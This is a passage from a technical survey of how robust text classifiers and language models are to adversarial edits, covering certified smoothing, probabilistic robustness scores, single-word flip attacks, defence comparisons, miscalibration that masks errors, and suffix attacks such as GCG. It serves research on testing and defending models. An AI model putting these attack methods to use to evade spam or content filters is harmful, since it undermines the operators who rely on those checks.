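Spam messages and IMDB reviews have nearly the same average length, but smoothing lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on spam and 5.2 points on IMDB, and the certified radius is three times as large on spam. Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", whereas evidence of spam or fake news is spread through the text.

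The median radius of 6 on spam is the largest that a 90% deletion rate can certify. At 95%, the median rises to 10 and accuracy stays at 97.81%. AG News items are too short for such rates. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word item contain no words, and accuracy falls to 25.05%, about the same as guessing among four topics. RanMASK does slightly better than CERT-ED on AG News, perhaps because masking preserves the length of the text and the positions of the surviving words.

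CERT-ED took 3.3 seconds to certify an IMDB review on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 13.3 seconds for RanMASK. It is faster because it deletes 90% of the words, which leaves very short copies, while RanMASK's copies are as long as the original. CERT-ED also trained about twice as fast per pass through the IMDB data as ordinary RoBERTa. Labelling a review without certifying it needs only the first 1,000 copies, but that still means running the base classifier 1,000 times instead of once.

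### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed rate treats a 100-word review and an 800-word review alike, although the longer one can lose a larger share of its words. In AdaptDel, the deletion rate for a text of n words is

rate(n) = max( p_min, 1 − k/n )

so long texts keep about k words on average. With p_min = 0.9 and k = 23, the IMDB setting, the rate is 90% for a 100-word review and 97% for an 800-word review. A variant, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

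The proof is more complicated because inserting or deleting a word changes the deletion rate for every other word, so the probabilities of getting the same copy from the two texts are no longer in a fixed ratio. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore calculate what the worst possible base classifier could do, given the vote shares on the original text. For each radius, the program checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions. These checks take less than 5% of the running time, and running the base classifier takes most of it.

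The table gives accuracy on unaltered text, with the mean certified radius in brackets. CERT-ED and AdaptDel use a base rate of 90%. The version of Yelp used here has five labels.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.25% | 58.57% (0.75) | 56.98% (0.99) | 56.22% (0.77) |
| IMDB | 93.48% | 88.26% (2.35) | 87.99% (2.86) | 88.06% (2.77) |
| SpamAssassin | 98.02% | 97.81% (5.03) | 97.73% (6.25) | 96.93% (12.35) |
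| LUN | 99.16% | 98.20% (4.94) | 97.88% (5.65) | 95.09% (10.69) |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that the mean radius grew by over 50% on average and the number of covered texts rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Both figures depend mostly on AdaptDel+'s results on spam and unreliable news (LUN). On IMDB, AdaptDel+'s mean radius is 18% larger than CERT-ED's, but the median number of texts it covers is slightly smaller (10^14.0 against 10^14.5). On LUN, doubling the radius lowered accuracy by three points.

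The results are weakest on Yelp, where all the smoothed classifiers lost more than ten points of accuracy and their certificates cover an average of one word or less. Telling a four-star review from a five-star one probably depends on small details, which most of the randomised copies lose.

AdaptDel+ certified an IMDB review in 1.8 seconds, after a one-time calibration of 12 hours. AdaptDel took 2.9 seconds. On the spam dataset, AdaptDel took 4.1 seconds in the full run and CERT-ED took 3.3, but AdaptDel was 20% faster than CERT-ED in a separate, standardised test on the same dataset.

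### CluCERT and large language models

CluCERT needs only a language model's answers, so it works on models available only through a paid service. It certifies a text in five steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the top ones.
2. The method masks some of these words at random and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, repeating this to make 1,000 copies.
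3. It groups the copies by the similarity of their sentence embeddings and keeps only the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies.
5. The method calculates a radius from the vote.

Wang, Jin and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each dataset. They compared CluCERT with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masked words. All three methods worked on shortened texts.

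| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, average radius | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News, average radius | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |

CluCERT prepared its copies about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it takes replacements from a word list instead of generating them with a language model. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News. Those figures are for Vicuna, while the certified radii are for a different model, so they do not show how much accuracy was lost to obtain the radii, and neither model is current.

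There are several reasons to treat CluCERT's radii as estimates. If an attacker changes d of the n words and each copy keeps s of them, the share of copies that keep at least one changed word is at most

Δ = 1 − C(n−d, s) / C(n, s)

This plays the same role as 1 − p^r in the deletion certificate. CluCERT multiplies it by a factor γ, meant to be the highest chance that the label differs when a copy keeps a changed word. Setting γ to 1 would be safe, but Wang, Jin and colleagues set it to the leading label's vote share, which assumes that keeping a changed word is roughly independent of the model's answer. This assumption is doubtful because an attacker chooses the words that matter most to the answer. With two labels and a leading share of 0.9, using 0.9 for γ instead of 1 raises the permitted Δ from 0.40 to 0.44.

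The proof also requires both texts to give the same copy whenever the mask hides all the changed words. This condition fails if the replacement depends on the hidden word. For example, if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", masking might replace the original word with "considerate" and the altered one with "courteous", so the copies would still differ.

Clustering causes another problem because a changed word can affect which copies are in the largest group. The certificate uses the shares in that group, but the proof only limits how far the shares can move among all the copies. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text. Changing one word in the full text could make the language model keep different words, and the certificate does not cover that.

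### What a radius of two words means

CERT-ED and AdaptDel split text at spaces and delete whole words before the model's tokeniser runs. Any number of typos inside one word therefore count as one substitution, however many tokens they produce. Adding or removing a space counts as two edits, because it turns one word into two or two into one. A radius of 2 covers two typos that do not add or remove a space, but only one typo if that typo may add or remove one. If a method counts the model's tokens instead, the radius must be converted from token edits to character edits.

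A few edits can change a text's correct label, which limits how much an accurate classifier can certify. If a classifier gives different labels to two texts that are d edits apart, their certified radii must add up to less than d, because otherwise some text between them would need both labels. A classifier that labels both "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" correctly must therefore have a radius of 0 on each. It could only achieve a higher certified accuracy at radius 1 on this pair by mislabelling one of the texts.

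A few edits matter less in a long text, but two can still reverse a review's verdict if the reviewer states it in a single sentence. It would usually be harder to change the label of a 385-word satirical article with eight edits.

In the CERT-ED table, SatNews has the largest median radius in words, but AG News has the largest as a share of the text. The median radii are about 5% of the words in an AG News item, 2% in a SatNews article and 1% in an IMDB review. The right unit depends on the purpose, since a spammer may need to change only a few words in a long message, while a paraphrase changes a large share of any text.

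Real attacks can exceed these radii. TextFooler changed about 13 words per IMDB review in its original experiments, and a radius of 2 gives no guarantee against that many changes.

### Whether the guarantee is worth its cost

Proponents of smoothing argue that a certificate remains valid against any new attack. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that new attacks routinely break defences tested only against known ones, and that adversarial training often protects poorly against attacks not used in training. Smoothing also works with transformers, whose robustness is hard to prove from their weights.

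The vote also helps beyond the certified radius, but without a guarantee. With a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED's accuracy under TextFooler was 54.0% on IMDB, compared with 8.0% for ordinary RoBERTa. On spam, the figures were 95.5% and 36.2%. Part of this advantage may come from the ten-minute limit on each attack, since a vote is much slower to query and timeouts counted as failed attacks. On SatNews, every Clare attack on CERT-ED timed out, so its 93.2% accuracy under that attack is its accuracy on the unaltered texts.

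The case for smoothing is strong in spam filtering. It lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, attackers have a reason to keep trying, and changing a few words rarely turns spam into a legitimate message. The case is weak for five-star ratings on Yelp, where smoothing lowers accuracy by more than ten points and the guarantee covers changes to only about one word. Even for spam, the guarantee stops at the radius. If the radius is 6, it doesn't cover a spammer who changes seven words, and the operator can judge the filter's robustness to such changes only from the results of past attacks.

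## Scores for typical changes

Attack scores and certificates both concern the worst member of a perturbation set. An evaluator can instead measure how much of the set the classifier gets right. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define this share for a text x with correct label y as

PR(x) = (number of texts x′ in B(x) with f(x′) = y) / (number of texts in B(x))

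The error share is 1 − PR. Robust accuracy counts a text only if its PR is exactly 1. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) allows the variants to come from any chosen distribution, as the average-case score does.

### Why random tests miss errors

Suppose a review has five replaceable words with nine synonyms each. Counting the original words, that makes 10^5 = 100,000 texts. The classifier mislabels only one of them, the text that combines the most damaging synonym for each word. The chance that 1,000 random variants all miss this text is

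(1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.99

A random search would need about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding the error. A directed search might need only 46 queries. It could try each of the 45 synonyms on its own, pick the one that lowers the margin most at each of the five positions, and then test those five together. This greedy search may fail if the words interact.

Real classifiers show a similar gap. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues' attacks on BERT succeeded more than 89.7% of the time by changing 4.5 words on average, but over 90% of the perturbation sets had a PR above 0.9. They suggest the high PR explains why classifiers that are easy to attack still cope with ordinary noise. However, 0.9 is a lenient threshold because it allows an error on one variant in ten.

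### Estimating the share from a sample

Most perturbation sets are too large to count, so evaluators estimate the share from random variants. If the error share is p, the chance of seeing no error in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

p ≤ 3/n

with 95% confidence. If 1,000 variants produce no errors, the error share is probably below 0.3%. That is consistent with a share of zero, but also with the one error in 100,000 above.

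When some variants do fail, Yang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size. To estimate the share to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to take

n > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the score to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires a sample of about 18,400 variants. The required sample size does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, so the same number is enough whether the set contains 100,000 variants or 10^31.

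These limits apply only to the set of variants the evaluator sampled from. If all 1,000 variants come from one review, the 0.3% limit holds only for that review. For estimating the average error share over a whole test set, drawing one variant from each of 1,000 randomly chosen reviews is better than drawing 100 variants from each of ten.

Very rare errors need another method. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which calculates one small probability as the product of several larger ones. For text, it might start with 1,000 random variants and keep the 100 with the lowest margins, using the highest of those 100 margins as a cut-off. It would then copy the 100 until there were 1,000 again, alter the copies at random without letting their margins rise above the cut-off, and repeat. If the cut-off reaches zero after five rounds, the estimated error share is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.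 The method depends on low-margin variants leading towards the errors, so it can miss an isolated error, as greedy search can.

### The choice of distribution

PR gives every variant the same weight, but people do not make every typo equally often. Of the 2,951 variants of the "sern" film review, 2,600 have three typos, so most reviews in a uniform sample are badly typed. If the classifier fails only on "sern", the classifier's error share is 0.03%.

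If a typist hits the wrong key for each letter 1% of the time, independently, the probability of typing "sern" with no other typos is 0.01 × 0.99^25, or 0.78%. The classifier's error is then 23 times as likely as under uniform sampling, although the classifier and the perturbation set are the same. If the classifier failed only on one variant with three typos, uniform sampling would overstate the risk of an error.

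A report that gives this share should therefore also state the sampling distribution, ideally one based on a record of real typing errors. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the distribution is unknown.

### Statistical estimates for BERT

In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) estimated such shares for two checkpoints of a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. They used RoMA, a method that runs the classifier on up to 1,000 variants of a text and fits a normal distribution to the confidence scores of the runner-up label. The fitted curve gives a probability of error even if the sample contains few errors or none.

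| Checkpoint | Swaps with similar words | One wrong character, sampled | One wrong character, all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 97.18% | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final | 96.60% | 93.94% | 93.84% |

The sample of typos covered 500 sentences with 500 variants each, and its results were within 0.2 points of the exhaustive count. But the typo scores were not normally distributed, even after a transformation meant to make them so, so this agreement is better evidence for sampling than for the fitted curve. Word-swap scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one checkpoint and 75% with the other.

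An average of 94.61% does not show how many sentences have at least one harmful typo. A sentence with 100 letters has 2,500 single-letter replacements, so an error rate of 5.4% would mean about 135 harmful ones. Robust accuracy would be zero if every sentence failed at that rate, but about 95% if one sentence in 18 failed on all its variants and the rest never failed.

Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks that do not process text, and the two results were within one percentage point of each other each time. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, presents this as evidence that RoMA is accurate enough for mission-critical uses. That conclusion is too strong, because the six networks had error shares between 10.6% and 95.4%, and a method that can be off by one point cannot reliably distinguish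 a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200.

### ρ: changing a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, propose a score that is partly typical-case and partly worst-case. Take every text x that the classifier labels correctly and pair it with every word w in the vocabulary. Let S(x, w) be the texts made by replacing one word of x with w. Then

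ρ = share of pairs (x, w) for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x, w)

The score ρ averages over words but takes the worst position for each word. A four-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 120,000 possible replacements but only 30,000 pairs of review and word. If 3,000 words each flip the label at just one position, ρ is 90% for this review, although 97.5% of the individual replacements leave the label unchanged.

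A related score, κ(w), is the share of texts that the word w can flip at some position. ρ is 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary. On AG News, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts. Neither score accounts for meaning, so both count correct label changes as failures.

Testing every replacement took 197 GPU hours for AG News and 115 for MR, so Xu and colleagues developed a faster method:

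1. Mask each word of the text in turn and compute the gradient at the mask's embedding.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how each vocabulary word at each position would change the probability of the correct label.
3. Test the most promising replacements first, and stop after a fixed number of failures in a row.
4. Test the words that flipped the most other texts with the same label, each at its most promising position, with the same stopping rule.

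The faster method can miss flips but never reports false ones, so it gives an upper bound on ρ. For BERT, it apparently gave 91.5% on AG News and 86.4% on MR, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

They also built an attack, SP-Attack, and a defence, SP-Defense. SP-Attack tries the 50 words with the highest κ at every position. SP-Defense continues training on texts with one word replaced. Most replacements are chosen using gradients, and the others are random or are words typical of another label. The table gives percentages before and after the defence, with ρ measured on test texts. An attack counts as successful only if the USE similarity is above 0.8.

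| Classifier and dataset | Unaltered accuracy | ρ | SP-Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 93.7 → 94.3 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 |
| BERT, MR | 87.7 → 87.5 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 80.6 → 79.3 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 |
| BERT, hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 94.0 → 94.3 | 91.6 → 93.6 | 89.9 → 43.1 |
| DistilBERT, MR | 85.9 → 85.1 | 72.7 → 79.6 | 73.2 → 73.4 |
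| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 78.7 → 78.2 | 74.3 → 80.2 | 85.1 → 73.0 |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 93.3 → 92.0 | 72.9 → 91.6 | 94.2 → 68.4 |

Before the defence, BERT had a ρ of 90.1% on AG News, but the attack succeeded on 82.7% of the items. The two figures are compatible because only about one word in ten flips an average item, but the attacker needs just one.

The defence helped in most cases. On test texts, it raised ρ by an average of 8.7 points for BERT and 8.4 for DistilBERT. The larger average gains in the paper's abstract, 14.6 and 13.9 points, were measured on texts in the training set. The values of ρ after the defence may be too high, because the defence trains the classifier on replacements chosen using gradients much like those the faster method uses to look for flips.

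Attacks can succeed more often even when ρ rises. For DistilBERT on MR, training on random replacements alone raised ρ from 72.7% to 78.1%, while SP-Attack's success rate rose from 73.2% to 92.2%. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which random changes during training made correct answers more likely but left worst-case robustness near zero.

### When the correct label is sensitive

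A classifier that often changes its answer when the text is edited may be fragile, or the edits may be changing the correct label. Block sensitivity helps distinguish these cases. Its original form, which *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)* (2011) credits to Nisan, applies to functions of zeros and ones. It is the largest number of non-overlapping blocks of the input such that flipping all the bits in any one block changes the output.

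Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted this idea to language. Let f(x) run from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. For each block of words P, a language model proposes replacements that fit the rest of the sentence, and the variance of f over these replacements measures how much the label depends on that block. The block sensitivity is

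bs(f, x) = max over divisions of x into blocks P_1, …, P_k of Σ_i Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P_i )

A block contributes 1 if half of its replacements are clearly positive and half clearly negative, 0.36 if one in ten has the opposite label, and 0 if the label never changes. The total is therefore a weighted count of the blocks where an edit can reverse the label.

"A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.93. Replacing "seductive" alone does not make it negative, because the language model generates only favourable words to go with the other adjectives, so a longer stretch has to change. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scores 1.88, and an edit in any of three separate places can make it negative, such as changing "funny" to "bleak".

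Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks. Sentiment classification had low values, mostly below three, while some reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had much higher values. Within SST-2, sentences that mixed positive and negative phrases were more sensitive, and length made no significant difference.

Sensitivity is meant to be a property of the task, but the estimates used RoBERTa's answers in place of the correct labels, so a fragile model could inflate them. Hahn and colleagues therefore had people label the altered versions of 60 SST-2 sentences. The sensitivities computed from their labels correlated strongly with the estimates (0.85), and the gap between sentiment and the reasoning task remained.

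To measure fragility, an evaluator has to compare changes in the classifier's answer with changes in the correct label. Suppose people label 100 altered versions of a review and say that the sentiment has changed in 30. The classifier changes its answer on 32 versions, including 27 of those 30. Its flip share is 32%, but it wrongly changes its answer on only 5 of the 70 versions whose label stayed the same, or 7%. It also wrongly keeps its answer on 3 of the 30 versions whose label changed, and these errors make it look more robust by lowering its flip share.

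Sentiment usually has low sensitivity, so if a classifier's prediction often flips after small edits to a plainly favourable review, that is good evidence of fragility. Frequent flips are weaker evidence when the review is like the "painfully funny" one, where many natural edits change the sentiment.

### Accidents and deliberate searches

A typical-case score is right for accidental typos, because nobody chooses them to cause an error. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue for a similar standard for neural networks in general, requiring a network to be robust with a probability of at least 1 − ε over realistic inputs instead of on every input.

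Tao and colleagues' noise curves are scores of this kind. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) gives another example, from a test of how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on unaltered text, at 71.8%, but it lost almost nine times as many points to random typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3. A loss of 1.3 points is only six or seven of the 500 requests in the test, and the test used one random set of typos, so another set could give a noticeably different figure.

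Even a tiny error share matters at scale, because a service with one error per 100,000 texts would make about 100 errors on ten million texts. The share is still the right measure at that scale, but a sample of 1,000 texts is far too small to estimate it.

The typical-case score is the wrong one when somebody is looking for errors. If 1% of random variants cause errors, a person who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one. Directed search is much more effective. Steger and colleagues, for example, found that chosen token splits did far more damage than random ones.

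An attacker can also reuse a successful change. Xu and colleagues found that inserting "online" made a classifier repeatedly label business stories as technology news. Once spammers know a word like that, they will put it in as many messages as they can, and an error share estimated from accidental changes will no longer apply to the texts the filter receives.

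## Whether the scores agree and carry over

A robustness score is useful mainly for predicting how a classifier will handle edits that were not in the test. Someone choosing between two spam filters wants the one with the better score to still be the better one after spammers change their methods. An evaluator can check this in four ways:

- Run a different attack and see whether the classifiers stay in the same order.
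- Change the perturbation set, for example from synonym swaps to added text.
- Let the attacker study the defence and adapt to it.
- Repeat the test on another dataset or another family of models.

### Eleven defences under the same rules

Researchers who propose defences usually choose their own attack settings, so their scores are hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, applied eleven defences to BERT and attacked every version under the same limits. Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements, and an altered text needed a USE similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The attacks could replace up to 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review, with a query limit of 50 times the number of words.

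The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the defences. PGD-K and FreeLB++ train on adversarial changes to the embeddings. SAFER and RanMASK are smoothing methods, but here they average the scores of the altered copies instead of taking a vote.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial texts added to training | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
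| PGD-K | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

Eleven defences make 55 pairs. The next table shows how many pairs stay in the same order when one part of the test changes (a few pairs are tied). The last column shows the number of reversals in which the two defences are at least five points apart on both tests.

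| Change in the test | Same order | Reversed | Reversed by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler to TextBugger, AG News | 46 | 8 | 0 |
| TextFooler to BERT-Attack, AG News | 30 | 23 | 2 |
| AG News to IMDB, TextFooler | 27 | 26 | 15 |

TextFooler and TextBugger take their replacements from the same kind of word vectors, and their rankings of defences largely agree. BERT-Attack takes its replacements from BERT, so its perturbation set is different, and its ranking agrees with TextFooler's only slightly more often than chance. Much of that disagreement may be noise, because each score comes from 1,000 texts and a gap of less than about four points between two defences could be sampling error.

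Some defences change order between datasets, by more than sampling error can explain. Adding adversarial texts to the training data beats PGD-K by 14 points on AG News but loses to it by 7 on IMDB. IMDB reviews are about five times as long as AG News texts, the limit on replaced words is lower for them, and the smoothing methods used 16 copies per review instead of 100, so it's unclear which difference matters most. FreeLB++ came first on both datasets, but otherwise a ranking from AG News would have been nearly useless for choosing a defence for film reviews.

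FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, modifies FreeLB by removing the small norm ball that limits changes to the embeddings and by taking more steps. This raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.6% to 51.5%. That result is probably too favourable, because they used 30 steps, the number at which accuracy under their attacks peaked. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB (41.8% against 43.9%). On IMDB, its lead over SAFER under BERT-Attack is 1.4 points, although Li and colleagues report that it beats every other defence there by a large margin under all three attacks.

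Some defences also depend on knowing which synonyms the attacker will use. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues gave attackers and defenders synonym lists from different word vectors. When they gave the defenders the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, which trains on the region spanned by each word's synonyms. The higher figures are correct for a perturbation set agreed on in advance, but they are a poor forecast of accuracy against a spammer who uses a different synonym list.

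### High confidence can hide errors

Many attacks choose each edit by watching the classifier's probabilities, so a classifier can defeat them by giving probabilities that barely change. The softmax function turns the scores F_k into probabilities:

P_k = exp(F_k / T) / Σ_j exp(F_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Suppose a review scores 6 for positive and 2 for negative, which gives a probability of 0.982 for positive. Replacing one word lowers the positive score to 5 and the probability to 0.953, so TextFooler keeps the replacement and looks for another. At a temperature of 0.05, both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1. Because the rounded probability has not fallen, TextFooler discards the replacement, even though it moved the review closer to an error.

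Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on DeBERTa, a transformer encoder, with the MR film reviews. Acting as the attacker, they then fitted a new temperature on ordinary labelled texts, so that the probabilities matched how often the classifier was right. They attacked this rescaled copy and tested the resulting texts on the original classifier.

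| Classifier | Unaltered text | TextFooler, before and after rescaling | DeepWordBug, before and after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% (not rescaled) | 20.1% (not rescaled) |
| The same, at a low temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Trained with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
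| PGD with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

In the second row, dividing every score by the same number tripled accuracy under TextFooler, even though robust accuracy stayed the same on any perturbation set. The division never changes which score is highest, so this classifier gives every possible text the same label as the ordinary one.

The last three classifiers became overconfident by accident, so a developer could easily have published the 56.5% in good faith. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to one step of DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images. The step rescales every gradient to the same length. Adding it to ordinary training raised the average confidence on adversarial texts from 86.0% to 99.9%.

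Running other attacks would have given some warning. BAE's result for the low-temperature classifier was 37.7%, only about six points above its result for the ordinary one. The temperature would not have affected an attack that uses only labels.

Extreme underconfidence can also hide errors. When a model's average confidence was 50.00007%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting a temperature to ordinary texts lowered accuracy only to 31.5%, but searching for the temperature at which the attack did best lowered it to 22.0%.

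Rescaling requires the raw scores, and an attacker who receives only rounded probabilities can't undo the rounding. Such an attacker could instead reuse texts that fooled the ordinary classifier. Raina and colleagues found that this lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but less than rescaling did.

Voting has a similar effect. When Li and colleagues switched SAFER from averaging scores to majority voting, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered text stayed the same. The same switch raised RanMASK's accuracy under attack from 21.5% to 68.6% with 5% of words masked, and from 37.9% to 47.9% with 90% masked. The larger gain at 5% makes sense because copies missing only a few words nearly all get the same label. The vote share therefore stays near 100% until the label is about to change, which gives the attack little guidance. Li and colleagues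 attribute the gains to this loss of guidance and recommend averaging scores when testing a defence. Part of the gain may still be real, since voting and averaging are different rules. CERT-ED also votes, which is another reason for caution about its accuracy under TextFooler.

Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, seems to give a real improvement. It forces the network to push the scores of different labels further apart. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy after rescaling rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one point.

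### Model size and added text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models make more robust classifiers. They replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer and trained it on 20,000 examples per task. The models came from the Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion) families, and the tasks included IMDB and spam.

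Every attack only added tokens to the end of the original text, which synonym lists don't allow. One attack tried random strings of ten tokens, of which there are about 10^47 with a vocabulary of 50,000. A second, GCG, also added ten tokens but improved them with gradients, much as HotFlip does. A third, BEAST, built a string of 25 tokens one at a time. Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand to confirm that the additions did not change the correct label.

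Larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models also seemed more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Accuracy on unaltered spam was at least 98% for the smallest and largest models in both families, so it did not indicate these differences in robustness.

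The results for adversarial training were more consistent. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Whether the protection carried over depended on what changed:

| Training attack | Test attack | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
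| GCG, text at the end | BEAST, text at the end | Yes, at all sizes |
| Random tokens | GCG | Partly for small models, less for large ones |
| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text 90% of the way through | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text at the start | No, at any size |

Moving the added text from the end to the start removed the protection, even though the attack, the number of tokens and the classifier stayed the same. This illustrates how narrow a score can be, although the test with text at the start used only one training run.

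The score also depends on how much computation each side uses. For spam, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model they plotted, so attackers gain if both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%.

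Larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually have the advantage if this continues. They are extrapolating from models with at most 12 billion parameters and one attack method. Using more computation for an attack steadily raised its success rate in all their experiments.

### Comparing language models with older classifiers

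Liang and colleagues ran PivotAttack and seven other label-only attacks on both BERT and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. All eight attacks succeeded less often against Qwen2.5 than against BERT on Yelp, MR and Amazon reviews, but more often on Yahoo, where the task is to sort texts by topic.

On SST-2, which model looked more robust depended on the attack. Three attacks, including PivotAttack, had a lower success rate against Qwen2.5, and five had a lower rate against BERT. PivotAttack's two rates are only one percentage point apart, while those of an older attack, HLBB, were 17.8% for BERT and 26.8% for Qwen2.5. The results have no error bars, so the one-point difference may be due to chance. But someone who ran only HLBB would conclude that BERT was clearly more robust on SST-2 and that Qwen2.5 was more robust on MR, a very similar dataset. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, and the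 results may not hold for the much larger ones behind commercial services.

### The review and the instruction

A fine-tuned classifier receives only the review. A prompted language model also receives an instruction, such as "classify the text as positive or negative", so its answer f(I, x) depends on both the instruction I and the review x. Robust accuracy, as defined for text classifiers, is measured by varying x while I stays fixed, whereas much of the recent work on "prompt sensitivity" varies I.

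A typo in one review can make only that review's label wrong, but *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) points out that an error in the instruction can make the model misunderstand the task and fail on every text. Its examples of such errors for sentiment classification include typos, such as "clahsify", and replaced words, such as "emotion" for "sentiment".

Harmless formatting changes can matter as much. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between the solved examples in a prompt can move accuracy by 30 points. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the instruction changed the models' ranking. *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) recommends using standard prompts and combining the results of several prompts.

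To separate the two, an evaluator can test every instruction with every version of the reviews. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Instruction | Unaltered reviews | Reviews under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% |
| B | 84% | 58% |

Changing the instruction from A to B lowers the score on unaltered reviews by 8 points. Attacking the reviews lowers it by 32 points under A and 26 under B. If the evaluator had tested the unaltered reviews with A and the attacked ones with B, the 34-point drop would have combined the effects of the instruction and the attack. The evaluator should also rerun the attack for each instruction, because an altered text that causes an error under A may not cause one under B.

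More reviews don't make up for too few instructions. Testing two instructions on 10,000 reviews gives a precise estimate of accuracy for each instruction, but only two values from which to estimate how much accuracy varies between instructions.

Which score matters depends on who can make the change. The operator of a review site writes the instruction once and can test it before use, while anyone can submit a badly typed or hostile review. Averaging over several instructions is reasonable for comparing models in general, but the operator needs the score for the instruction the site uses.

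*Brittlebench* (2026) tries to separate prompt sensitivity from task difficulty by altering the prompts of existing benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning. A language model judged whether the alterations were valid, using 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and alteration. This is better than assuming the alterations are valid, but the judge may share the weaknesses of the models being tested.

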